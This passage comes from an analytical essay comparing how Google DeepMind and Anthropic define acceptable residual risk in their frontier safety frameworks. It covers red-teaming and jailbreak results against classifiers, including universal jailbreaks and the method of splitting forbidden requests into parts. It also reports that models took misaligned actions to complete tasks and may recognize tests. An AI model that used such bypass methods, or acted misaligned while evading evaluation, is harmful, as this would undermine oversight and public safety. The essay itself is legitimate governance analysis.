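That may well have been right. If removing the guardrails makes each user 100 times more likely to cause harm, but the model has 10,000 times fewer users, the total risk falls by a factor of 100. This holds only if vetted users are no more malicious or careless than the public, and if nobody steals their access. The framework has no rule for how much a narrower release can make up for weaker safeguards.

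Google comes closest to naming a quantity when it describes how it reviews a release. It will consider the safeguards adequate if the evidence suggests that "the increase in likelihood of harm" from the deployment has fallen to an acceptable level. The standard therefore limits how much the deployment raises the likelihood of harm, rather than the total likelihood, but Google does not say what level is acceptable.

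### Where the deployment test does not apply

For misuse, safeguards have to pass the test only before external deployment. Until then, only the security condition applies, so Google can keep training a model that has reached a misuse threshold, and give it to its own staff, without determining that the deployment safeguards are good enough. Google reasons that background checks and access restrictions already deal with misuse by insiders.

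A model that speeds up AI research or resists oversight could cause harm without a malicious user, so for those thresholds the test also covers "high-risk" internal deployments. Google's examples are building its internal security infrastructure and automating machine learning research. Version 3.0 covered "large scale" internal deployment instead. The new term fits the risk better, because one agent with access to security systems may be more dangerous than thousands of employees using a model to draft emails. But it is harder for outsiders to enforce, because Google decides which uses are high-risk, whereas an auditor can count users.

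The deployment test never applies to further development. A model reaches Google's highest threshold if it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers" at Google working on AI capabilities, at about the same cost. Google could continue to train such a model without finding its deployment safeguards adequate, as long as one of the three security conditions held. OpenAI at least promises to halt development of a Critical model until it has written a standard for such models.

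A footnote lets Google skip the full capability assessment for low-risk external releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. An internal body must find that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a threshold. This shortcut is reasonable because it assumes the worst about the model, but it means outsiders can have access to a model before Google has fully assessed its capabilities.

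### "Balancing safety with innovation"

Google ends section 1.3.5 by saying that safeguards should be "proportionate with expected impact of a model's risk, thus balancing safety with innovation". It calls proportionality "central" to deciding whether a safeguard has reduced the risk "to acceptable levels". The cost of a safeguard can therefore affect what counts as acceptable, not only whether an expensive safeguard should be used against a small risk.

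The invented model from earlier carries a risk of 0.6 expected deaths a year after safeguards. Suppose an extra filter would halve that risk but also block many legitimate biologists. Under a fixed ceiling of 0.5, the developer has to add the filter or hold back the model. Under Google's note, the developer could decide that the filter would block too many legitimate biologists to justify the reduction in risk, and that 0.6 is acceptable. OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" reads more like a ceiling.

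Google already makes this trade-off openly when it recommends security levels. It acknowledges that well-resourced states might want to steal a model that greatly helps with cyberattacks. It still recommends only Level 2+, which it designed with insiders and non-state groups in mind, reasoning that society can adapt and automated defences may help. It considers stronger security and "the resulting costs to innovation" probably unwarranted. For a model that can automate AI research, Google recommends Level 4 despite the effect on innovation. Readers can see the reasoning behind both choices, but Google does not promise to publish similar reasoning about deployment safeguards for each model.

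### What the safety case adds, and who reviews it

At Google, a safety case has to connect test results to the conclusion that severe risks have been reduced to an acceptable level. If a release depends on refusals, for instance, the safety case would need evidence that attackers can't get around them by splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts.

The role of the safety case changed slightly between versions 3.0 and 3.1. In version 3.0, the assessment of safeguards "takes the form of a safety case", which reviewers had to find adequate. In version 3.1, every model that reaches a threshold gets a residual risk assessment, and a safety case supplements it only at a critical level. Reviewers now decide whether the residual risk is acceptable, with the safety case as part of the material. The change extends some review to less dangerous models. It may also make it easier to approve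 a release when the safety case has a gap but reviewers are comfortable with the overall risk.

Google assigns the review to "the appropriate governance function" but doesn't identify it in the framework. In its yearly report on responsible AI, Google (2026) names a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases, and a Futures Council of senior managers and Alphabet board members that gives advice. The forum probably accepts residual risk, but Google could clarify this by naming the reviewer in the framework.

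*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a 2026 review by a team member at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, criticises the framework for not telling readers who may block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. It also notes that Google promises to involve outside experts only "as needed".

Google doesn't commit to publishing safety cases either. It promises to "aim to share relevant information" with governments if a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. That promise doesn't cover a model whose risks Google considers well controlled.

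In practice Google publishes much more than this. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages and includes threat models, independent external tests, results on resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and the key assumptions behind its assessment of loss of control. But because the framework doesn't require such reports, Google could stop producing them without breaching it. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card in 2025, Fortune (2025) called this an apparent violation of promises the company had made to governments, including one at the Seoul summit, but those promises were separate from the framework.

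Long reports can also leave out steps in the reasoning. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an analysis that covers Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro, examines whether a reader can trace a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and some account of residual risk. It argues that when a step is missing, the public gets "a summary of institutional judgement". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* model card, from July 2026, has a small example of such a gap. In it, Google says it has "recently strengthened the mitigations across Frontier Safety". The disclosure is welcome, but it doesn't explain whether Google had found the earlier safeguards inadequate or was just adding a safety margin.

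### Gemini 3.1 Pro and the cyber alert

A model can pass without reaching the harder parts of the rule, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) reported that the model had reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical level, and that Google was continuing its mitigations. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* page, which tracks and comments on the document, notes that this was the second generation in a row to reach the alert threshold, after Gemini 3 Pro.

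Under version 3.0, which applied at the time, a model below every critical level automatically posed "an acceptable level of severe risk". The finding that Gemini 3.1 Pro had not reached the critical level in cybersecurity was therefore enough for Google to accept the risk in that area, without a safety case or a judgement on whether its safeguards were strong enough.

Outsiders with access to the model can measure how well it finds and exploits software flaws, but the critical level also requires the model to help enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. If an outside team got the model to break into a realistic company network, Google could accept the result and still say that the expected harm was not severe. Unlike OpenAI, Google gives no number of deaths or dollars for "severe". In its *Gemini 3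 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google called its estimates of harm "highly uncertain" for lack of data.

An alert gives outsiders little to hold Google to. Google has to assess how close the model is to the critical level and prepare a response. Version 3.1 adds that if the risks are still acceptable and the model is still far from that level, the response may include "updating the alert threshold". This is reasonable, because an alert that always triggers too early stops being useful. But a company that moves the threshold after each alert could gradually use up its safety margin. Outsiders could watch for this if Google published each alert threshold and every change to it.

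Findings about AI research are even harder to check, because the best evidence is inside Google. One heading in the Argon report reads "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". This finding bears directly on the critical level for models that have substantially accelerated AI progress, which Google says it may assess using information about its own progress.

The cyber finding will matter more as the models improve. On October 28, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Google's next model and described it as the company's strongest yet, with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity" capabilities.

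### Is judgement the right standard?

Google's defence is that the science of AI risk assessment is still developing, so its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". This is a serious argument, because if nobody can estimate the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack to within a factor of ten, whether a model meets a limit of 1 in 10,000 would depend mostly on the company's assumptions. A fixed limit on refusal rates would avoid that problem but would treat a pilot with fifty hospital researchers like a worldwide launch. Proportionality lets reviewers take such differences into account. The GovAI review supports the tracked levels for a similar reason, since they start a lighter process before a risk becomes severe. It also welcomes Google's decision to keep a single framework rather than write a separate one for regulators.

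But the same review concludes that Google still relies on internal judgement "with limited external accountability". It also finds the stealth threshold vague. A model reaches this threshold when Google "cannot rule out" that it could significantly undermine human control, but it is unclear which tests would decide that, and two competent teams could run the same tests and disagree about whether the model had reached it.

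Most of the other gaps have little to do with immature measurement. Google could say who can block a launch, when outside experts must see the safety case, and which of the three security conditions a model met. It could also publish, before testing, what result would make it delay a release, as OpenAI could with its efficacy thresholds.

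## Anthropic until 2026: safeguards "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse

Anthropic's first policy named a test result that would delay a release. In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (September 19, 2023), Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories. A model reached ASL-3 if, for example, it substantially raised the risk of a catastrophic attack compared with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic could deploy such a model only after world-class experts had attacked it (red-teaming) and failed to extract information good enough to significantly enable a catastrophe. When it announced the policy, Anthropic stressed the difference between passing such a test and merely promising to run one.

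The other ASL-3 requirements were more procedural. Anthropic had to keep the model's inputs and outputs for at least 30 days, screen its own staff's use as well as its customers', and test every form of access it offered. It expected red-teaming to take at least "many dozens of hours" per topic. It also promised to fix dangerous vulnerabilities promptly, and suggested a deadline of half the time an attacker would realistically need to cause a catastrophe.

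Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 15, 2024) replaced this list with a general standard and criteria for meeting it. Anthropic called the new requirements "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused" and said it wanted room to adapt as its understanding improved. But the change removed most of the figures. Version 2.0 mentions only "any necessary retention of logs", which is harder for an auditor to check than whether a company kept its logs for 30 days. The change was also smaller than Anthropic's description suggests, because the expert test in version 1.0 already concerned an outcome.

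### The clause and its seven criteria

Anthropic kept the new standard until it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), effective May 14, 2025, committed the company to evaluating whether its measures "make us robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". To claim that they did, Anthropic had to satisfy seven criteria.

| Criterion | What Anthropic had to show | Could outsiders test it? |
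|---|---|---|
| Threat modeling | A "compelling case" that it had mapped the ways people could catastrophically misuse the system | Only if they could read the case |
| Defense in depth | Several layers, each able to catch attempts that got past the one before | Partly, by attacking the product |
| Red-teaming | Realistic attackers are "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" information that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe | Yes, by attacking the product |
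| Rapid remediation | It will find and fix successful attacks before they meaningfully help an adversary | Partly, by timing how long a known attack keeps working |
| Monitoring | It has specified in advance what evidence would show that the system is "within the accepted risk range" | Only if Anthropic published that evidence |
| Trusted users | Other controls give equivalent assurance where vetted users get weaker safeguards | Hardly |
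| Third-party environments | The models meet the same criteria on partners' platforms | Partly, by attacking them there |

If Anthropic couldn't show all this, it had to restrict deployment and further scaling. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the policy, decided whether the company had met the standard. They had to share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on policy changes, but didn't need approval from either. They also decided how to interpret the policy where it was unintentionally ambiguous.

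### Robust to whom, and for how long?

The "capability in question" was mainly the ability to help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic's safeguards therefore had to be robust to attempts by fairly ordinary people. But these people don't have to be good at getting round safeguards, because someone more skilled may publish a method.

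The policy doesn't say how long "persistent" means. In a footnote, Anthropic declines to set the number of hours, the testers' level of access or a pass mark, because a sensible pass mark depends on how well the company monitors the system and how fast it makes repairs. This reasoning is fair, since a filter that breaks after 20 hours of expert work may be good enough if the company fixes it the next day, but is much less useful if the repair takes three months.

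The red-teaming criterion concerns information that attackers can extract "consistently", so a single forbidden answer does not breach the standard. The serious threat is a universal jailbreak, which Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* defines as a vulnerability that consistently gets past the model's safety measures across many topics. Even a universal jailbreak does not necessarily breach the standard, because the word "us" in the clause covers the company's monitoring and repairs as well as the model.

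The red-teaming criterion also compares the model's help with help from "other available tools". In version 1.0, Anthropic refused to count other companies' language models in its baseline, to avoid a "race to the bottom". By May 2025 it was measuring harm against the tools attackers had in 2023, so a rival's careless release could not make Anthropic's model look safer. But version 2.2 has an exception much like OpenAI's. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival was about to cross a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and this seriously endangered the world. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI and press the US government to act. Unlike OpenAI, it didn't promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

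### The case for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, for the model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not established that the model needed them but could not rule it out, and that its policy required it to treat such a model as having crossed the threshold. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), a redacted version of an internal document, argues that the safeguards were good enough.

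Anthropic acknowledges that the clause has several reasonable readings and adopts a mostly qualitative one, under which it must identify the most likely ways AI could help people get and use these weapons and put "significant obstacles" in their way. It rejects stricter readings, such as a duty to guard against every path or to stop 100% of attacks, partly because the costs would be out of proportion to the benefits. Those two examples are extreme, and many possible standards lie between significant obstacles and perfect ones. Anthropic also set out this reading in the same report in which it found the standard met, so it lost the protection that Koessler and colleagues see in fixing a level in advance.

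The threat model narrows the task further. Anthropic expected that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and therefore a universal jailbreak that left the model's abilities largely intact. It provisionally excluded shorter exchanges from its main analysis, and admitted that its protection was lower where a little guidance would be enough. The clause's wording doesn't quite match this threat model, because someone who spent three months breaking through the safeguards to ask a single question would surely count as persistent.

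Anthropic had trained the model to refuse, and added classifiers that screened inputs and outputs in real time. Slower, more powerful classifiers checked for jailbreaks afterwards. The company paid $1,500 to $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks, and hired firms to watch public forums and black markets for them. Once it knew of a jailbreak, it could often adjust the classifiers within 1 to 10 days. At first, according to Anthropic, the real-time classifiers covered only biological weapons. The threshold also concerned chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a critic could fairly ask what made the safeguards robust in those three areas.

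Anthropic supported its case with several tests:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons, on earlier classifiers | Of 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, 4 answered all eight |
| Earlier study with 405 invited testers | No universal jailbreak that drew out nearly as much detail as an unguarded model gives, in more than 3,000 estimated hours |
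| Known kinds of attack, run automatically on the release candidate (10,000 examples) | Blocked 99.7% |
| Attacks that had worked on an early version | Release candidate blocked 98.3%, the previous system 93.1% |
| Bug bounty and other red-teaming before release | "A small number" of potentially effective jailbreaks, all of which Anthropic said it could fix |
| Trial of rapid repair | Retraining on variations of earlier attacks cut the success rate of later ones from 11% to 0.53% |

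The public challenge is the most informative of these, and it offers evidence for both sides. The four successful testers each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average, which is a significant obstacle in the ordinary sense of the phrase. They also had a grader to tell them whether their answers were right. A real attacker would not have one, but a persistent attacker would be willing to spend 50 hours.

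Neither of the large human tests used the classifiers that Anthropic deployed. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) acknowledges that the prototype in the invited study withstood the attacks but refused many harmless requests. The deployed classifiers were smaller and were meant to refuse fewer harmless requests, so Anthropic warned that they might be less robust.

Anthropic also argued that jailbreaks tend to make a model's answers worse. In the public challenge, jailbroken answers scored lower than an unguarded model's on seven of the eight questions. This is weak evidence because, as Anthropic points out, testers usually moved on once they reached the pass mark. Better evidence comes from a small trial in which novices who used one jailbreak planned no better than novices with only internet search. Anthropic cautions that this result may not hold for other jailbreaks.

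The report contains one prediction that outsiders could try to check. Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available for "1 day out of 5–10, or less", which allows up to 73 days a year. The prediction doesn't specify how long each period of availability lasts, which matters a lot under Anthropic's own threat model. Thirty-six scattered days, each with a different jailbreak that soon stops working, would be of little use to someone who needs steady help, but 36 consecutive days might be enough and would fit the same prediction.

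Anthropic did not turn the prediction into a limit. It thought that if jailbreaks were available far more often, it would very likely notice and "consider costly remediations". But it committed the Responsible Scaling Officer to investigate and take corrective action within 30 days of learning of a change that could materially weaken the argument. The public version of the report omits the detailed threat models, so outsiders can't judge whether Anthropic made the "compelling" case for them that the first criterion requires.

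### What government testers found

Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, tested successive versions of the classifiers on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found vulnerabilities before and after deployment, including universal jailbreaks, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (September 12, 2025). Anthropic patched some of these, but one discovery led it to restructure its safeguards, which suggests a design weakness that an ordinary patch would not have fixed.

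These results show that the safeguards could fail, but the testers had help that few attackers get, including internal documentation and versions of the models with no protection. The red-teaming criterion concerns attackers with "realistic access levels". Anthropic gives no dates for the discoveries and repairs, so readers can't tell how long any weakness lasted.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers the wider industry. The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but it also saw progress. In tests of biological misuse on two leading systems released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the first and more than 7 hours to defeat the second. The institute doesn't name either system, though it credits the improvement to measures such as Anthropic's classifiers.

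The AI Security Institute's jailbreaks drew out forbidden information with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards, so a company can't count on jailbreaks to make answers less accurate. This finding is in some tension with Anthropic's case. The institute adds that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, since the information might be wrong or too hard for a novice to use. On February 17, 2026, it announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against "the best defended systems". If "robust" meant having no universal jailbreaks, the standard would therefore have been very hard to meet.

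### What a successful attack proves

Anthropic's wording was still easier for outsiders to test than OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" or Google's "acceptable level". Skilled testers could measure how many hours a successful attack on Claude took, how many questions it worked on and how good the answers were, and two teams could do this separately and compare results. No experiment on a product can show how much risk its maker considers acceptable.

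A successful attack alone is weak evidence that Anthropic has breached its standard. If a researcher publishes a universal jailbreak and Anthropic disables it three days later, the safeguards have failed but the company has met the remediation criterion. If the same jailbreak still works two months later, and independent experts confirm that it gives novices accurate and detailed help, Anthropic would struggle to defend the claim that its safeguards are robust. To show a breach, the researcher would therefore need evidence of the dates as well as the attack. If the jailbreak had stayed private, perhaps only Anthropic's records would show when the company first noticed it.

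The severity of a jailbreak also matters. In 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities. It grades them by how far they take attackers beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work on, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. The scale came after the 2025 standard and covers a different danger, but it shows why a count of successful jailbreaks is a poor measure of risk. A public jailbreak that yields only textbook facts may matter less than a secret one that gives reliable expert advice.

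### When the safeguards aren't ready

Anthropic promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if it found that a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not yet in place. Like OpenAI and Google, it did not define "acceptable levels", but it narrowed the meaning slightly by requiring interim measures to provide "the same level of assurance" as the ASL-3 standard while being faster or simpler to put in place. For example, Anthropic might block all of the model's answers on a dangerous subject.

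If no interim measure was adequate, Anthropic had to replace the deployed model with a less capable one or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. It also could not train an equally or more capable model until it met the security standard. These consequences were severe, and outsiders could see whether a model had been withdrawn. However, the company's own officials decided whether an interim measure was good enough, and "promptly" had no deadline. Anthropic also said the stronger restrictions "should rarely be necessary".

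### Which insiders the security standard covers

ASL-3 also had a security standard, which required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Version 2.0 excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk".

In version 2.2, which took effect in the same month as the activation, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state from the standard. An employee counted as "sophisticated", regardless of skill, if they had standing access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. The standard now covered only insiders without such access. If an employee with access had stolen the weights after May 14, 2025, the theft would not in itself have shown a breach.

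Anthropic argued that its main weapons scenario involves large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights. The small number of employees makes theft less likely but doesn't limit the damage, because one thief could put a copy without safeguards online for everybody. Anthropic considered nearly the same scenario in its deployment report and judged it unlikely, partly because of its security controls. It announced the narrowing in a change log that gave its reasons.

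### The shortfalls Anthropic disclosed in 2024

When it introduced version 2.0, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported four shortfalls:

- It completed a round of evaluations three days late.
- It changed the tasks in its test of autonomy without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage could have required.
- Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability.
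- The evaluations in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy called for between the tested model and a dangerous one.

Anthropic judged that all four posed "minimal risk". The last two are more serious than the first two, because weak testing without a proven margin could let a dangerous model pass as harmless. But all four concerned how Anthropic tested its models. None could have concerned residual risk after ASL-3 safeguards, because no Anthropic model operated under those safeguards until May 2025.

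Anthropic deserves credit for the disclosure, since outsiders could hardly have worked out the same information themselves. It then resolved some of the shortfalls by loosening the rules. For example, it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. It also promised to commission an outside compliance review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewers could have caught another late evaluation, but they were not asked to judge whether the safeguards were robust.

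## Anthropic since 2026: a "strong argument" and risks justified by benefits

Anthropic completely rewrote its policy on February 24, 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) says the old policy had committed the company to keeping its models' absolute risk acceptable, whatever its rivals did. Anthropic now thinks such a promise could backfire, because if it paused to build safeguards while rivals carried on without them, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

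The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to promote the industry-wide recommendations but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The old policy was less rigid than this account suggests, because version 2.2 already let Anthropic lower its safeguards in response to a reckless rival. But Anthropic needed a special reason to fall short of its full standard before the rewrite, whereas it now firmly commits to that standard only in special circumstances.

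### What version 3.4 requires

Anthropic had revised the new policy four times by July. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective July 8, covers four dangerous capabilities. For each, it summarizes Anthropic's plan and gives a recommendation for the industry.

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Does Anthropic expect to meet the industry recommendation? |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Yes, but without a guarantee |
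| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop novel ones | Extend protections of that strength to the likeliest new routes, and advise policymakers | It doesn't say |
| Sabotage by misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the overall risk | Yes, but without a guarantee |
| Automating research and development | Security research, logs of all critical AI development, alignment tests, better red-teaming and externally reviewed reports | It expects to "lead the industry", but guarantees no level of safety |

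The table leaves out cyberattacks, which OpenAI and Google both cover, and the nuclear and radiological weapons that version 2.2 included.

Anthropic's firmest wording about safeguards concerns known weapons, for which it says it "will maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections, including classifiers "at least as robust as" its initial ones. This is more specific than "robust to persistent attempts", because Anthropic could run the same attacks against the old and new classifiers and see which blocks more. Outsiders can't easily do this without access to the old system. The initial classifiers also date from 2025, so if attackers keep improving, a classifier that is only as robust will protect less each year.

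A footnote weakens the promise further by describing Anthropic's plans in the table as a summary of commitments made elsewhere, not "separate or additional plans". The closest rule elsewhere in the policy is that Anthropic will keep its safeguards in line with its published descriptions or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". Anthropic also "should make a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. Together, these passages arguably let Anthropic weaken a classifier temporarily as long as it reports the change.

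### The "strong argument"

For known weapons, the industry recommendation is that a developer should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using its products or stealing the weights. This keeps part of the old standard, because the argument will probably need a strong case that the safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent".

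The standard therefore limits the increase in the likelihood of catastrophe, but it requires only a strong argument that the limit holds. It doesn't define "strong" or "significantly" with a number. If a model raised one person's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 5 million, the chance would double but remain tiny, and two reviewers who agreed on those figures could still disagree about whether the increase was significant.

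Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's, and it thinks third parties should ideally decide which arguments are adequate. For now, its own chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

The recommendations get stricter for more dangerous capabilities. Once AI can automate research, a developer should also show that malicious insiders can't use its models to cause a catastrophe, with controls that cover even the chief executive. Version 2.2 had excluded sophisticated insiders from its security standard. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the change in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. But this is one of the recommendations Anthropic does not promise to meet on its own.

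### Risks "justified by corresponding benefits"

The acceptance standard Anthropic applies to itself is in its Risk Reports, which it must publish every three to six months. Each report must assess the risk that remains after safeguards and explain "whether, and if so why", Anthropic believes the risks "are justified by corresponding benefits".

This standard weighs a model's risks against its benefits instead of capping the risk. The invented model from earlier is expected to cause 0.6 deaths a year, so a ceiling of 0.5 would prevent its developer from releasing it, however useful it is. Under this standard, the developer can release it if it expects the model to save more than 0.6 lives a year, for example by speeding up medical research. It could also release a model ten times as dangerous if the benefits were ten times as large.

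Medicines regulators weigh benefits against risks in a similar way, but they have trial data on both, and the patients who bear the risks are usually the ones who benefit. A catastrophe caused by AI could kill people who never used the model. Anthropic also has to estimate the benefits of its own products, from which it earns money.

Read literally, the policy only requires Anthropic to explain its view on whether the benefits justify the risks. It does not forbid the company from proceeding if it concludes that they don't. A company seems very unlikely to publish that conclusion and proceed anyway, so the missing prohibition may matter little in practice.

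### When the argument depends on rivals

Anthropic has stricter rules for decisions based on marginal risk, the part that its own models add. If it determines that systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly on marginal grounds, it has to address four further topics in its Risk Report:

- how its models' capabilities and safeguards compare with its competitors';
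- how that comparison affected its assessment;
- what benefits come from keeping its models available or advancing the frontier;
- what it has done to alert the public and press for regulation.

If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the report. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it and then inform those two bodies. The extra approval is a real constraint, and version 2.2 required nothing similar for accepting residual risk. However, Anthropic itself decides whether the absolute risk is high and whether the role is major. It has not needed this argument so far because it has rated the risks low.

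An appendix adds three commitments that depend on what competitors do.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do | Must it delay if necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for its safety | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction | Yes |
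| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Both duties to delay no longer apply if even one careless competitor has a highly capable model, because Anthropic would then have no clear lead and couldn't say that all its competitors had strong safety measures. This follows from its theory that pausing alone doesn't help, but it means that the duties don't apply when the industry is at its most dangerous. Since version 3.1, the policy has stated that Anthropic may also pause in other circumstances, and the company says it would "strongly consider" doing so.

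### The threshold for a "highly capable" model

A model is "highly capable" if it crosses the threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it also makes external review compulsory for any Risk Report redacted so heavily that readers can't judge its conclusions. Anthropic has had trouble defining this threshold. Version 3.0 set it at the ability to compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), effective April 2, set it at either models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a doubling in the rate of progress that AI had probably helped to cause.

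Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improved threefold in a normal year, the combined improvement would be ninefold, and in a year at double the rate it would be about 81-fold ($9^2$).

The versions differ on the rate that has to double. In version 3.1, it was the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Version 3.4 adds the fastest sustained rate it has observed without such help:

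$$r \geq 2\max(r_0,\, r_{\text{past}})$$

Here $r$ is the current rate of progress, $r_0$ is the expected rate without AI, and $r_{\text{past}}$ is the fastest past rate. Suppose progress used to run at 1 unit a year and would now have slowed to 0.5, but AI tools keep it at 1. The model meets this part of the test in version 3.1, because 1 is twice 0.5, but not in version 3.4, which requires a rate of 2.

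Anthropic explains that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that in such a case progress might continue at a steady pace. The distinction is reasonable, but the change makes the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic's second Risk Report assesses its models as of July 15, one week after the change took effect.

### What the Risk Reports concluded

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) rated each of the four threats. The second report came out on August 14, and the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how the ratings changed.

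| Threat | February | August |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by misaligned AI | "Very low but not negligible" | "Low" |
| Automated research and development | "Very low" | "Low", with less confidence than before |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | "Very low but not negligible" | Higher than in February, but not above "low" |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" | No reported change |

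Anthropic raised the rating for misalignment after cybersecurity incidents involving its models, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It had seen models take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks. The company said its existing arguments would probably still support "very low", Webull reported, but it chose the more cautious rating because it was uncertain. This is one of the clearer examples of a safety margin in any of the frameworks, although Anthropic applied the margin to a label rather than a measurement.

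Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misalignment into numbered claims, so a reviewer can say exactly which step fails. Anthropic argues that its models probably can't do much harm covertly, that the misalignment it knows about would cause little expected harm, and that its safeguards would probably stop much of the rest. It also thinks a model is "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It supports this with four claims, based on earlier models, training experiments, the training of the current models and tests of their alignment. Each claim is only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

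Several moderately good pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Two independent checks that each miss a dangerous model one time in five would both miss it one time in 25, but if they fail in the same cases, because the model recognizes tests, both would miss it one time in five. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

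The report also covers Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic doesn't plan to release. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. The coverage is valuable because outsiders can't test Model 2 themselves.

### Where METR agreed and disagreed

METR has reviewed parts of both reports. Its strongest criticism was of the February report's section on automated research, where Anthropic rated the risk "very low". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support that rating, though the risk could still have been very low. In May, METR (2026) wrote that it expected Anthropic to change the public version. A revision may explain why the August blog post says that this rating "stays"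 at "low".

METR viewed Anthropic's separate report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 more favourably. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence "generally clearly represented" but wanted more analysis in places.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026) covered the August report and drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

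The review of the August section on misalignment was much lighter. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review's publication or redact any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. Even so, a company with this power can make its record look better than it is by blocking bad reviews.

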